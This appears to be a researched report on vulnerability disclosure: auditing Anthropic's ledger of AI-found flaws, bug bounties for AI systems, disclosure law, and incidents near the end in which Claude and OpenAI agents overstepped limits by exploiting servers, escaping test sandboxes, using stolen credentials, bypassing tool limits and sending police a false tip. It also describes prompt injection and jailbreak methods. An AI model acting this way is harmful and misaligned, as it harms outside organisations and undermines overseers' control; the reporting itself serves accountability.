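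In June, Garrity compared the new ledger with Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories, but the ledger marked only 27 findings as fixed. Anthropic then generally waited 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, which could explain part of the gap. That delay doesn't explain why the FreeBSD flaw was missing from the ledger, since its CVE record had been public since March. Only 14 of the ledger's entries included a CVE number, though Garrity found that every flaw the ledger had revealed had one.

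Garrity also complained that the ledger gave severity ratings without the CVSS metrics behind them. These metrics are the separate judgements that make up a score, such as whether an attacker needs a password. Without them, outsiders can't work out why Claude so often rates a flaw higher than its maintainer does.

The ledger then did not change for more than three months. Garrity (2026) found in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that in July it still had the same 1,611 entries Anthropic had listed at the launch, although CVE records for 126 of Anthropic's findings were public by then.

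Anthropic updated the ledger shortly before the September audit, but the ledger still listed 202 patched flaws while the dashboard showed 421. Garrity also found 82 CVE records in the main ledger and 70 in the separate list of CVE records, though the two counts should have matched. Because Anthropic had added entries in bulk, the "reveal" date on an entry could be earlier than the day the entry became public.

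In this audit, Garrity found the 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. This was possible only because Anthropic publishes each flaw's report and patch dates once a window closes. In an earlier case, the security company Aisle had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

One of Garrity's September conclusions is weaker. He doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the findings it had checked were real, because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones. But Anthropic also withdraws an entry when someone edits the document, because the edit produces a new hash, so a withdrawn entry can belong to a real finding.

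VulnCheck has its own interest in these results, because its posts end with an offer to try its products and a sceptical audit of a famous programme attracts readers. But Garrity works from public records and describes his methods, so a competitor or Anthropic could repeat the counts.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that the total number of records in the CVE database jumped after Mythos Preview was announced in April. This fits the claim that AI models are finding many more flaws, but the rise doesn't show which developer found them.

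### What Anthropic has corrected

By November the dashboard included the FreeBSD flaw and the CVE number that had been missing for a critical flaw in the publishing program Ghost. Anthropic had also begun to update the page about once a month and explain changes. It now has rules for handling mistakes, such as leaving a wrong CVE number visible with a line through it.

The ledger still showed far fewer fixes than the dashboard in November, and the severity ratings were still single words such as "high", without the CVSS metrics.

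A new chart on the dashboard compares Claude's severity ratings with those of the outside firms. Claude and the firms gave the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings. Claude rated 1,430 findings high or critical, and the firms gave 1,373 of them (96%) one of those two ratings. In May, the firms had agreed on only 69% of the confirmed flaws that Claude had rated that highly.

Claude may have become better at judging severity, but the way Anthropic chose the findings could also produce this result. The chart covers only the findings in the ledger, which are those Anthropic has reported or plans to report. By then, the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, over three times as many as the chart includes. Anthropic reports the most serious flaws first, so a finding that a firm downgraded to "low" is more likely to be in the queue than in the chart.

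### The missed deadlines

In June, Garrity counted ten findings that were past Anthropic's 90-day deadline and still secret, and another 168 that would reach it within a month. By late July, he counted more than 150 overdue. Anthropic acknowledged on 16 November that some serious flaws were overdue, and gave the maintainers of the affected software the extra 30 days.

Anthropic didn't say how many flaws were overdue or why it had missed the dates. Any serious flaw it reported by 22 May and hadn't published by 16 November will have been private for at least 208 days, more than twice the deadline, when the extra month ends.

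The delay may have helped maintainers, since many of these flaws probably had no patch. But the usual extension is 14 days on request, and Anthropic gave everyone in this group a month, whether or not they had asked. Anthropic reserves the right to adjust deadlines in "extenuating circumstances", but outsiders can't tell whether it used that clause or fell behind.

Outsiders can't count the overdue flaws exactly either. The deadline runs from the day of the report, but for a flaw that is still secret, the ledger shows only when Claude discovered it. At best, outsiders can save copies of the ledger to track what had been reported by a given date. Everything Anthropic had reported by 22 May, for example, was past the 90-day deadline on 20 August.

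Anyone can check Project Zero's list to see which reports are overdue. On 3 November, five of the six overdue flaws were in Google's own Android and Pixel products. One Pixel flaw had been open for 231 days. Customers and journalists can use the list to ask Google why it hasn't fixed these flaws, but the list doesn't make Google fix them any faster.

### Who benefits from a high count

Anthropic sells the models and also counts the flaws they find. It chooses which projects to scan, pays the firms that check the results and decides what the totals include. Its page about Glasswing now opens with an invitation to apply for access to its most capable models for security work (Anthropic, 2026), and a large number of serious flaws helps advertise that access.

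Anthropic's number is larger partly because it describes all 5,087 findings that maintainers had received by November as "vulnerabilities". No outside firm had checked 3,225 of them, and Anthropic itself labels these as possibly including false positives. That warning appears further down the page, but news reports usually repeat the first number.

Anthropic has also published unflattering figures, including the small share of reported flaws with a known patch, which a company interested only in advertising would have left out. The conflict of interest is therefore a reason to check the figures, but it doesn't show that they are false.

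The same problem affects other programmes. HackerOne, one of OpenAI's partners in Patch the Planet, says it measures success by the risk it removes rather than the volume of reports. But OpenAI pays for the programme, and the public tally begins with the number of potential bugs reported.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published in April, Bruce Schneier and David Lie compared Anthropic's early announcements to a highlight reel. Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed with Claude's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but not how often the model raised false alarms. Schneier and Lie pointed to tests in which similar models found nearly every real bug but also reported flaws in already-patched code. Anthropic answered part of this criticism in May, when it published the share of checked findings that were real, but most of the candidate flaws have still had no outside check.

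### Why developers withhold details

Developers have a good reason to keep some of this information secret. A vague hint was enough for Chainguard to find one of the PHP flaws overnight. If Anthropic named every project with an unpatched critical flaw, attackers would know where to point their own models. Small projects would be in the most danger, because they have little code to search and often only one person to fix the flaw.

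The argument for secrecy applies to names, descriptions and exploits, but not to totals. If Anthropic reported that 150 serious flaws, somewhere in 680 projects, were past their deadline, attackers would learn nothing useful, but users and regulators would learn that the company wasn't keeping to its own policy.

### Three ways to check more

Better statistics would be the easiest improvement. Anthropic could publish the number, age and severity of overdue flaws without naming any project. These numbers would still come from Anthropic, but outsiders could check many of them if the ledger also gave the date of each report. Anthropic could also send every maintainer the exact document behind the hash. A maintainer could then confirm that the report was on the ledger, and if several couldn't find theirs, the public would know that the list had gaps.

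Project Zero's early notices name the product but not the flaw. This suits a company like Apple, since attackers already search its image-handling code and Apple has the staff to respond. For a library maintained by two volunteers, the same notice would give attackers a hint about where to look. A developer could name large vendors immediately and list small projects only by hash.

Schneier and Lie want independent audits as well. An auditor could examine the secret records, which no public list can replace. To test whether the ledger is complete, the auditor could draw 300 findings at random from the model's raw output and look for them in Anthropic's records. If 1% of all findings were missing, the chance that a sample of 300 would include none of the missing ones is

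0.99^300 ≈ 5%

So if all 300 were there, the auditor could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% were missing. The auditor could also have experts check 400 of the 31,590 candidates that the outside firms hadn't reviewed by November. That would show what share are real to within about five percentage points. The check would take about two weeks at the firms' average pace since May.

An audit would give one more party access to the secret details, though the auditor could work on Anthropic's premises and take none of them away. Payment is harder to arrange, because an auditor that Anthropic chose and paid, as it does the firms that check its findings, would have a reason to please it. Someone else should choose the auditor, and the auditor should be free to publish the results without Anthropic's approval.

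Even a perfect audit of the records couldn't show which flaws the models miss. Schneier and Lie expect models to do best on the kind of code they learned from, such as popular open-source projects, and worse on software for medical devices or industrial controls. They therefore want funded access for academic researchers and specialists in those fields, who could test the models on software that Anthropic's engineers don't know well. Outsiders can do some testing without Anthropic's help. Aisle reproduced many of the published Mythos examples with smaller public models, though a flaw is easier to find once someone has described it.

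## How are flaws in AI systems themselves reported and fixed?

Outsiders who test AI models also find flaws in the models and in the products built around them. When they report these flaws, the AI developer has the maintainer's role of receiving the report and fixing the flaw. Many developers run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports.

### Four kinds of flaw

The software around an AI model can have ordinary security bugs. For example, if changing a number in a web address opens another customer's conversations with an AI assistant, the company can fix the faulty access check as any website would. AI developers are as vulnerable to break-ins as other companies. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI.

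Prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions in text the model reads. For example, a stranger sends the user an email with a hidden instruction to forward every message from the bank, and the user's AI assistant forwards them. This works because language models can't reliably separate the text they are working on from the instructions they should follow.

A jailbreak is a way to get around a model's safeguards, and the attacker is the user. For example, someone might reword a question about growing a dangerous virus until the model answers it. A universal jailbreak gets the model to answer almost any forbidden question.

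An AI assistant can behave harmfully even when no one is attacking or misusing it. For example, it might flatter a user into a bad decision or encourage a distressed person's delusions.

Attackers can combine flaws in AI systems. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It could have let an attacker impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

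### What it means to patch a model

Coordinated disclosure suits ordinary bugs, because the same steps trigger them every time and a patch removes them. The same input may trigger other kinds of flaws on one run but not the next, because models choose their words partly at random.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty for misuse and safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. A prompt injection qualifies only if it works at least 50% of the time (OpenAI (2026)). The rule spares OpenAI's staff from chasing attacks they can't reproduce, but an attack's success rate is a poor measure of danger. An injection that works 10% of the time wouldn't qualify, yet an attacker who emails it to 1,000 users would hijack about 100 assistants.

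OpenAI's announcement also doesn't specify how many times a finder has to run an attack. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding in at least five of ten runs, so it would often pass a short test. Its chance of succeeding in at least 50 of 100 runs is only about 3%.

Fixing the flaw is even harder. A developer can retrain the model on examples of the attack, add a classifier (a second model that screens inputs or outputs), or limit what the product can do. Retraining may teach the assistant to ignore the reported email but not the same instruction written in French or as a poem. If retraining lowers the attack's success rate from 50% to 1% per attempt, an attacker who can try 100 independent variants still has a 63% chance that at least one works.

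Limiting what the product can do is closer to a conventional patch. If the assistant has to ask before it sends mail to a new address, a hijacked assistant can do less harm, as long as users read the question before they click. Asking also makes the assistant slower to use, and it doesn't prevent jailbreaks, where the user wants the harmful answer.

Fixes to hosted models are easier to distribute than fixes to the software in earlier sections. When OpenAI changes a model on its own servers, every user gets the change at once without installing anything. This isn't true of software that customers run themselves, or of models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

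A single flaw can also affect many developers. Developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so an attack on one model often works on another. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak may therefore have to contact a dozen competing developers, each with its own reporting form.

### What developers will pay for

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) collected the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products for *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They found no way to report a flaw to 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often policies that mentioned some of these flaws accepted reports of them.

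| Flaw | Mentions | In scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other customers' data | 9 | 9 |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 7 | 1 |

The numbers are small and date from August 2025 or earlier, but the pattern is clear. Companies accept reports of flaws that break a conventional security rule, whatever the method, and mostly refuse reports that a model merely produced something it shouldn't. Content problems such as discrimination, toxic output and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about them.

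The companies most often explained an exclusion by saying that the behaviour was expected or had no demonstrable impact. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives more specific reasons for excluding jailbreaks, noting that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session and that the supply of jailbreaks may be infinite. Google also found it hard to tell when two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because it pays only the first person to report a flaw.

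The first reason holds for rude jokes but not for instructions for a weapon, which can harm people outside the session. The last reason concerns how to run a bounty and has little bearing on whether jailbreaks matter. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* shows that a developer can pay for jailbreaks if it defines them narrowly. Accepted applicants try to get past Anthropic's classifiers and extract detailed answers to a fixed set of questions about biological threats. Because the questions are fixed, entries can be compared.

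The table compares five programmes.

| Programme | Pays for | Excludes | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Security flaws | Model-safety issues | $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, account abuse | Jailbreaks | $7,500 |
| Anthropic model-safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Ordinary security bugs, which have their own channel | $35,000 |
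| Google AI programme | Security and abuse flaws in AI products | Jailbreaks | $30,000 |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty | Security flaws that affect customers | Harmful content, injections that affect only the attacker | $30,000 |

OpenAI pays up to $172,000 for a bug report, including bonuses, but only for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is about 23 times its top safety reward of $7,500 (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*). To earn the full safety reward, a finder also has to recommend steps to fix the problem. This requirement is reasonable for a website, but an outsider can't see how OpenAI trained the model and may not know what would change its behaviour.

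OpenAI and Anthropic also have programmes that the table doesn't compare in full. OpenAI occasionally pays for jailbreaks in private campaigns. One offers $25,000 to approved researchers who get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of the campaign's biology questions, according to a forum post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. Anthropic opened a bounty for security flaws to the public in May 2026 (Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne*).

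Google's position on prompt injection is less clear. Its current AI bug bounty programme excluded prompt injections at its launch in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. But a survey of reporting systems published in 2026 found that Google accepted three of the four categories of prompt attack. Google probably judges the result instead of the technique, so an injection that changes a victim's account would count and one that only produces odd text would not. Researchers had also found the old rules confusing. In TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, two Google managers admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear".

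Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays up to $30,000 for reports of flaws that let an attacker inject code, but at most $8,000 for those that let an attacker manipulate the model's output. It pays nothing for reports of ways to leak the hidden instructions that Microsoft gives the model. Copilot uses OpenAI's model, and Microsoft tells finders to report flaws in that model to OpenAI. A finder outside both companies may not be able to tell whether a flaw is in Microsoft's software or OpenAI's model.

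### Secrecy and legal protection

Some AI developers demand more secrecy about flaws in their own systems than they allow the maintainers of other software. Anthropic is moving to a 30-day disclosure deadline for serious flaws in other people's software. But people who join its model-safety bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

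One argument for this difference is that a jailbreak that no longer works on Claude may still work on a competitor's model or a downloadable one, whereas a patched flaw in a library is harmless to anyone who has updated. Anthropic could address that concern by withholding only the jailbreak's exact wording, but the agreement also covers descriptions of the safeguards, so participants can't tell the public how well those held up.

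Microsoft forbids finders from disclosing a reported flaw until it is fixed, and from releasing exploit details for another 30 days. Under its *Bounty Program Guidelines*, anyone who imposes a deadline for the fix loses the bounty, so a finder who applied Project Zero's disclosure deadline to Microsoft would not be paid. OpenAI asks finders to keep a flaw confidential while it works on a fix and sets itself no time limit. Its policy for reporting flaws in other organizations' software has no time limit either.

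OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. It doesn't assign CVE numbers to jailbreaks, hallucinations or other model-safety problems, and generally doesn't assign them to flaws on its own servers (OpenAI (2025)). Only OpenAI can update those servers, but CVE records also serve as a public history. Without a record, a customer may never learn that an assistant was open to attack for, say, six months before OpenAI fixed it.

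People who find flaws also need legal protection, because breaking into a system can violate computer-crime and copyright law even when the motive is good. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and within its rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws and in 18% of the others.

Microsoft promises not to sue researchers or report them to the police for accidental or good-faith breaches of its rules. It won't share a researcher's name with an affected third party without the researcher's written permission, and it passes on the content of a report only after that party promises not to take legal action. Microsoft's promises don't bind anyone else, though, and it alone decides whether a breach was in good faith.

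Researchers who look for jailbreaks also risk losing their accounts, because their work resembles misuse. OpenAI bans accounts that repeatedly trigger its monitoring, and it had to switch the bans off for government testers. A promise not to sue doesn't stop a company from banning a researcher halfway through a study. Anthropic provides free access to a version of its model for authorised attacks, but only to researchers it has accepted into its bounty programme.

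### How developers have responded

Testing works best when testers work closely with the developer. In May 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it access to prototypes, to versions of the model with some safeguards removed, and to the reasoning of the systems that monitor conversations. The teams met about once a week, and after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, UK AISI attacked them again.

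UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting how it enforced its rules. It also retrained classifiers on the kinds of attack UK AISI had found. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. UK AISI's experts could still find universal jailbreaks, but only by using sophisticated techniques and triggering so many alerts that an ordinary user would probably have been banned. Repeated repairs made attacks harder but still possible, which is probably the most that patching a model can achieve at present.

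OpenAI also fixed the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. OpenAI chose to publish both examples, and in both, government bodies with direct access to its engineers found the flaws.

Independent researchers report more mixed experiences. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a way to guess the topic of an encrypted conversation with a chatbot from the size and timing of the data the chatbot sends. The researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the flaw by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to fix it, and several never answered despite repeated attempts to contact them.

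Another group found a way to extract the hidden reasoning that models write before they answer. The group used it on reasoning that people had unknowingly left in public datasets and recovered 182 passwords and other credentials. A researcher named Green had reported the underlying flaw in May 2026, but the providers saw no security implications, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). The group then sent its own report with the recovered credentials as evidence, which seems to have changed the providers' minds. Every provider acknowledged the report, and the attacks stopped working.

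Developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to steal secret keys from coding agents made by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft-owned GitHub. GitHub first dismissed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, and later paid $500. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10, paid $100 and added a warning to its documentation. None of the three published an advisory or a CVE record, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

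These agents run inside customers' own projects, so customers with an old version had to update it themselves, but they received no notice to do so. Even if no patch can fully prevent prompt injection, a public warning would have let customers remove the agent's access to the keys.

No study has measured how long AI developers take to fix reported flaws or what share of reports they refuse. Piao and colleagues studied what companies promise. Individual cases are not a reliable substitute, because researchers are more likely to write about a dispute than a routine repair, and companies prefer to publicise their quick fixes. Developers could easily publish how many reports they receive, accept and fix each quarter, and how long a fix typically takes. Anthropic already publishes comparable numbers for the flaws it finds in other people's software.

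### One report for many developers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposed a common system for reporting flaws in AI. It argued that many researchers either don't report the flaws they find or tell only one of the developers affected. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises the proposals.

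People who find flaws would fill in a standard report with the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the rule it breaks. If the flaw is in a model's output, they should also include how often the bad output appears. A developer could then see, for example, that an attack worked in 12 of 200 runs and decide for itself whether that is serious, which is more useful than a fixed threshold of 50%.

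Developers would offer a safe harbour to anyone who follows their testing rules, since ordinary terms of service often forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection. They would accept reports about safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and let people submit them anonymously.

A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected, including competing developers, companies that build on their models and government agencies. It would set the date of publication for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time. The center would act as an external coordinator with far more parties involved, so leaks like the one in the PHP case would be a risk. Its central store of unfixed jailbreaks would also be an obvious target.

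The process for reporting and fixing flaws in AI systems is only partly in place. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Three allowed anonymous reports. OpenAI's security form had 7 fields, and the longest form had 53. The paper found little evidence that developers make reports public or share them with competitors.

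FLARE-AI introduces a tool of the same name for reporting flaws in AI systems. A finder answers a few questions, six of them compulsory, and gets a report that other software can read. The finder can keep the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once. By default the tool stores nothing on a server, which avoids the danger of holding reports in one place. The finder also indicates at the start whether the flaw involves sexual images of children. If it does, the tool directs the finder to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence may itself be a crime.

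OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design the tool, and several organisations have committed to receive reports through it. Its builders haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The tool can deliver a report, but it can't set a publication date or make competitors talk to each other, as the proposed centre could.

In late July 2026, the security company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into real systems during its tests. Irregular regarded this as one issue, but nobody coordinated when the public would be told. The four companies disclosed it separately over seven weeks, with Google last (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

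The other proposals have made some progress. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of problems that aren't security flaws, as Longpre and Appel wanted, but its scope is narrower than they proposed. Under a new European standard for AI security, developers and operators should have a disclosure policy, according to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*.

### When evaluators publish without warning

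Independent evaluators face the same choice as others who find flaws. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for their work. Evaluators should have enough access to the model, disclose who pays them and keep control of their conclusions. The standard also requires them to publish a disclosure policy and follow it (requirement 5.4). SecureBio, a Forum member that tests models for biological risks, lets developers see its reports in advance and mark business secrets, but does not let them remove unfavourable results.

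The non-profit evaluator Transluce published its disclosure policy in August 2026. It generally gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities and waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to a longer period. Transluce counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if it is clearly undesirable, gives malicious people real help in the near term and has a feasible technical fix. This category includes universal jailbreaks. Transluce treats most other problems, such as flattery, deception and bad mental-health advice, as behavioural flaws, and decides case by case whether to warn the developer.

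The main reason for the difference is sound. Secrecy protects people only from attackers, and a chatbot can encourage someone's delusions without an attacker's involvement. Publishing the flaw right away lets users switch from a product that might harm them. Many behavioural flaws are also unsolved research problems, so a developer couldn't fix them in 60 days.

The argument from feasible fixes is weaker, because the lack of a fix can be a reason either to publish or to hold back. There is little reason to delay publishing a model's tendency to flatter if nobody can fix it, but publishing a universal jailbreak that nobody can fix gives attackers a tool that keeps working. Transluce classes universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities even though they may fail its own test of having a specific fix. It would be simpler to ask whether the details would help someone do harm. By that test,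 some of the flaws Transluce classes as behavioural also need care, including the sexual grooming of minors and extremism, where a working prompt could help an abuser. Transluce allows for this by reserving the right to withhold dangerous details.

Advance notice can also spoil the evaluation. Suppose Transluce finds 100 prompts that make a model give dangerous medical advice and sends them all to the developer. The developer could train the model on those 100 and truthfully say that none of them works any more, even if the flaw remains. If Transluce sends only 20, it can test the other 80 afterwards to see whether the developer fixed the flaw or only the examples. Transluce therefore reserves the right to withhold some of its prompts.

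An evaluator may have tested an old version or misread a result, and a few days' notice would let the developer point this out without delaying publication much. SecureBio's practice of sharing reports with developers first seems better in this respect than giving no warning, as long as the developer can't block publication.

A 60-day deadline would have been too short for some developers to fix the Whisper Leak security flaw. If all 28 providers heard of it in June, Mistral and Microsoft took more than 60 days to fix it. Transluce could have agreed to extend the deadline for them, since both were working on a fix. Transluce may also give no notice to developers that have retaliated against researchers or that don't offer a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue people who report flaws.

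## What do the laws allow, protect and require?

Transluce chose its own 60-day limit, as Google and Anthropic chose their deadlines. No general law in the United States or the European Union sets how long a finder must wait before publishing a flaw. Criminal and copyright laws restrict how people may look for flaws, and newer laws require software makers to report some flaws to governments.

### Enforcing a disclosure policy

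To have a US court hold a developer to its disclosure policy, a maintainer would normally need a contract or a clear promise that they had reasonably relied on. OpenAI disclaims both in the last sentence of its policy. Anthropic's policy has no such disclaimer, but it mostly states aims, so a court would struggle to find a definite promise in it.

A promise made directly to one maintainer could be easier to enforce. If a developer writes "we will not publish before 1 June" and the maintainer schedules the fix for 30 May, publishing on 10 May would break a specific promise that the maintainer relied on. The maintainer would still have to show a loss, and it is hard to put a monetary value on a volunteer's lost weekend. A hospital hacked after the early publication would have a weaker claim, because the developer promised it nothing.

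The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that mislead consumers, even in documents that aren't contracts, and has often done so over privacy policies. In theory, it could also act against a developer that routinely ignored a deadline advertised in its disclosure policy. But it would have to show that the deadline mattered to consumers, and few of them have heard of such policies.

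### Reading code, testing a copy and probing a live system

Open-source licences allow anyone to read the code of the web program with the SQL injection flaw in its login page. A finder may also install the program on their own laptop and type database commands into its login page. But typing the same commands into the login page of a bank that runs the program can be a crime, because the computer belongs to the bank.

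The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. According to the legal news site Mondaq, it forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Practically any computer on the internet counts as "protected". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people exceed their authorisation only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, so someone who misuses data they were allowed to open doesn't break this law.

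The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exception for security research, but since May 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for testing, investigating or correcting a flaw in good faith. The work must be designed to avoid harm, and the finder must use the results mainly to make such systems safer. Looking for a flaw in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a state prosecutor could still bring charges under state law and the owner could still sue. Similarly, a company's safe harbour binds only that company.

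The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids breaking digital locks on software, such as encryption that hides the program inside a car or a medical device. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, including one for good-faith security research on devices and programs that the researcher lawfully acquired. In 2024 the Librarian renewed the security research exemption but refused a separate one for researchers who get around the safeguards of generative AI models to study problems such as bias. The Copyright Office reasoned that account bans and terms of service were holding those researchers back, and that an exemption from copyright law would not remove either.

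In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised. The Act includes no defence for good-faith research. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was looking at adding one.

A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentional access to computer systems "without right" by getting past a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. Whether researchers are protected depends on national law. Since 2023, Belgium has protected researchers who report a flaw promptly to the national cyber agency, do no more than they need to prove it, and don't publish without permission. Portugal added an exemption in 2025. EU copyright law also lets licensed users observe, study and test a program even if the licence forbids it, which makes testing their own copy easier than under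 many US licences.

Anthropic's rule is to test closed-source software only with permission, though the law may not require permission to test a copy on Anthropic's own machines. OpenAI's policy doesn't mention permission. Most of the flaws in the two companies' public counts are in open-source code, where the legal risk is lowest.

Good intentions don't make an attack on someone else's computer lawful. In *Cyber Offense*, Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026) imagine an email company whose security team has mapped a criminal gang's servers and found a flaw in its ransomware tools. They point out that the law treats attack and defence very differently, even though the two are becoming harder to tell apart. OpenAI's idea of a system that repairs vulnerable websites across the internet would face the same legal obstacle unless every owner agreed or a new law allowed it.

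### When Claude acted on real websites

These rules assume that a person decides which computer to enter. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude made that choice itself. During tests and internal use, Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and accessed data that a site had put behind an access token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

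*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a test model sent 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 also sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area".

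Anthropic said the cases had minimal impact and that it had notified every agency involved. It withheld the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. Claude had therefore found flaws nobody had asked it to look for, on machines Anthropic had no permission to test. Anthropic's disclosure policy doesn't cover these flaws, so its publication deadlines don't apply.

The visa forms attracted the most attention but look least like hacking in the legal sense, since anyone may open a public form. Laws against false statements to the government might be more applicable, but the main federal one covers only people who lie knowingly and wilfully. Running commands on a server through a flaw is much closer to what the CFAA forbids. Getting past a token or a fee may also violate the CFAA, depending on how the site enforced the limit.

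Anthropic had already reported four more serious cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems. An evaluation partner had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and a fourth among transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned a broader selection of 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged and found no other cases as serious.

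In another test, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with its cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on, which was the institute's normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

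OpenAI's agents have done something similar. The company disclosed in July that they had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*. They got out through a zero-day, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026). OpenAI's disclosure policy also covered that flaw if it was in another company's software.

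### Can a developer commit a crime through its agent?

No court has decided whether the CFAA applies to the July cases. Techdirt describes a general view among commentators that it probably doesn't, since the law requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. In an early CFAA case, by contrast, Robert Morris had written the Morris worm of 1988 to enter other people's computers, though he hadn't meant to cause the damage. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law required him to intend the access, not the damage.

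The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) argues that a CFAA provision on recklessness might apply to a company that disables a capable model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to outside networks, because doing so may be reckless. Executive Order 14409 also tells prosecutors to prioritize enforcement, which the firm thinks raises the risk for companies that test models this way. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* replies that even the provisions on reckless or accidental damage apply only if the access was intentional.

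The blog post's reading fits the text better. The provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. To convict a developer, a court would have to treat the model's intention as the company's, or find that starting such a test counts as intentional access to whatever the model breaks into. Recklessness would be easier to argue when the tester had switched on internet access, as in the British exercise, than when a partner had left it on by mistake. But prosecutors would face the same difficulty with intent under British law, which requires the defendant to know that the access is unauthorised.

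A developer that failed to take reasonable care might be liable for ordinary negligence, which doesn't require intent. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that the owner of a tiger is responsible for not locking its cage. The comparison becomes more persuasive with each incident. In June, a developer could plausibly say it hadn't expected its model to escape, but by October several developers had reported such escapes.

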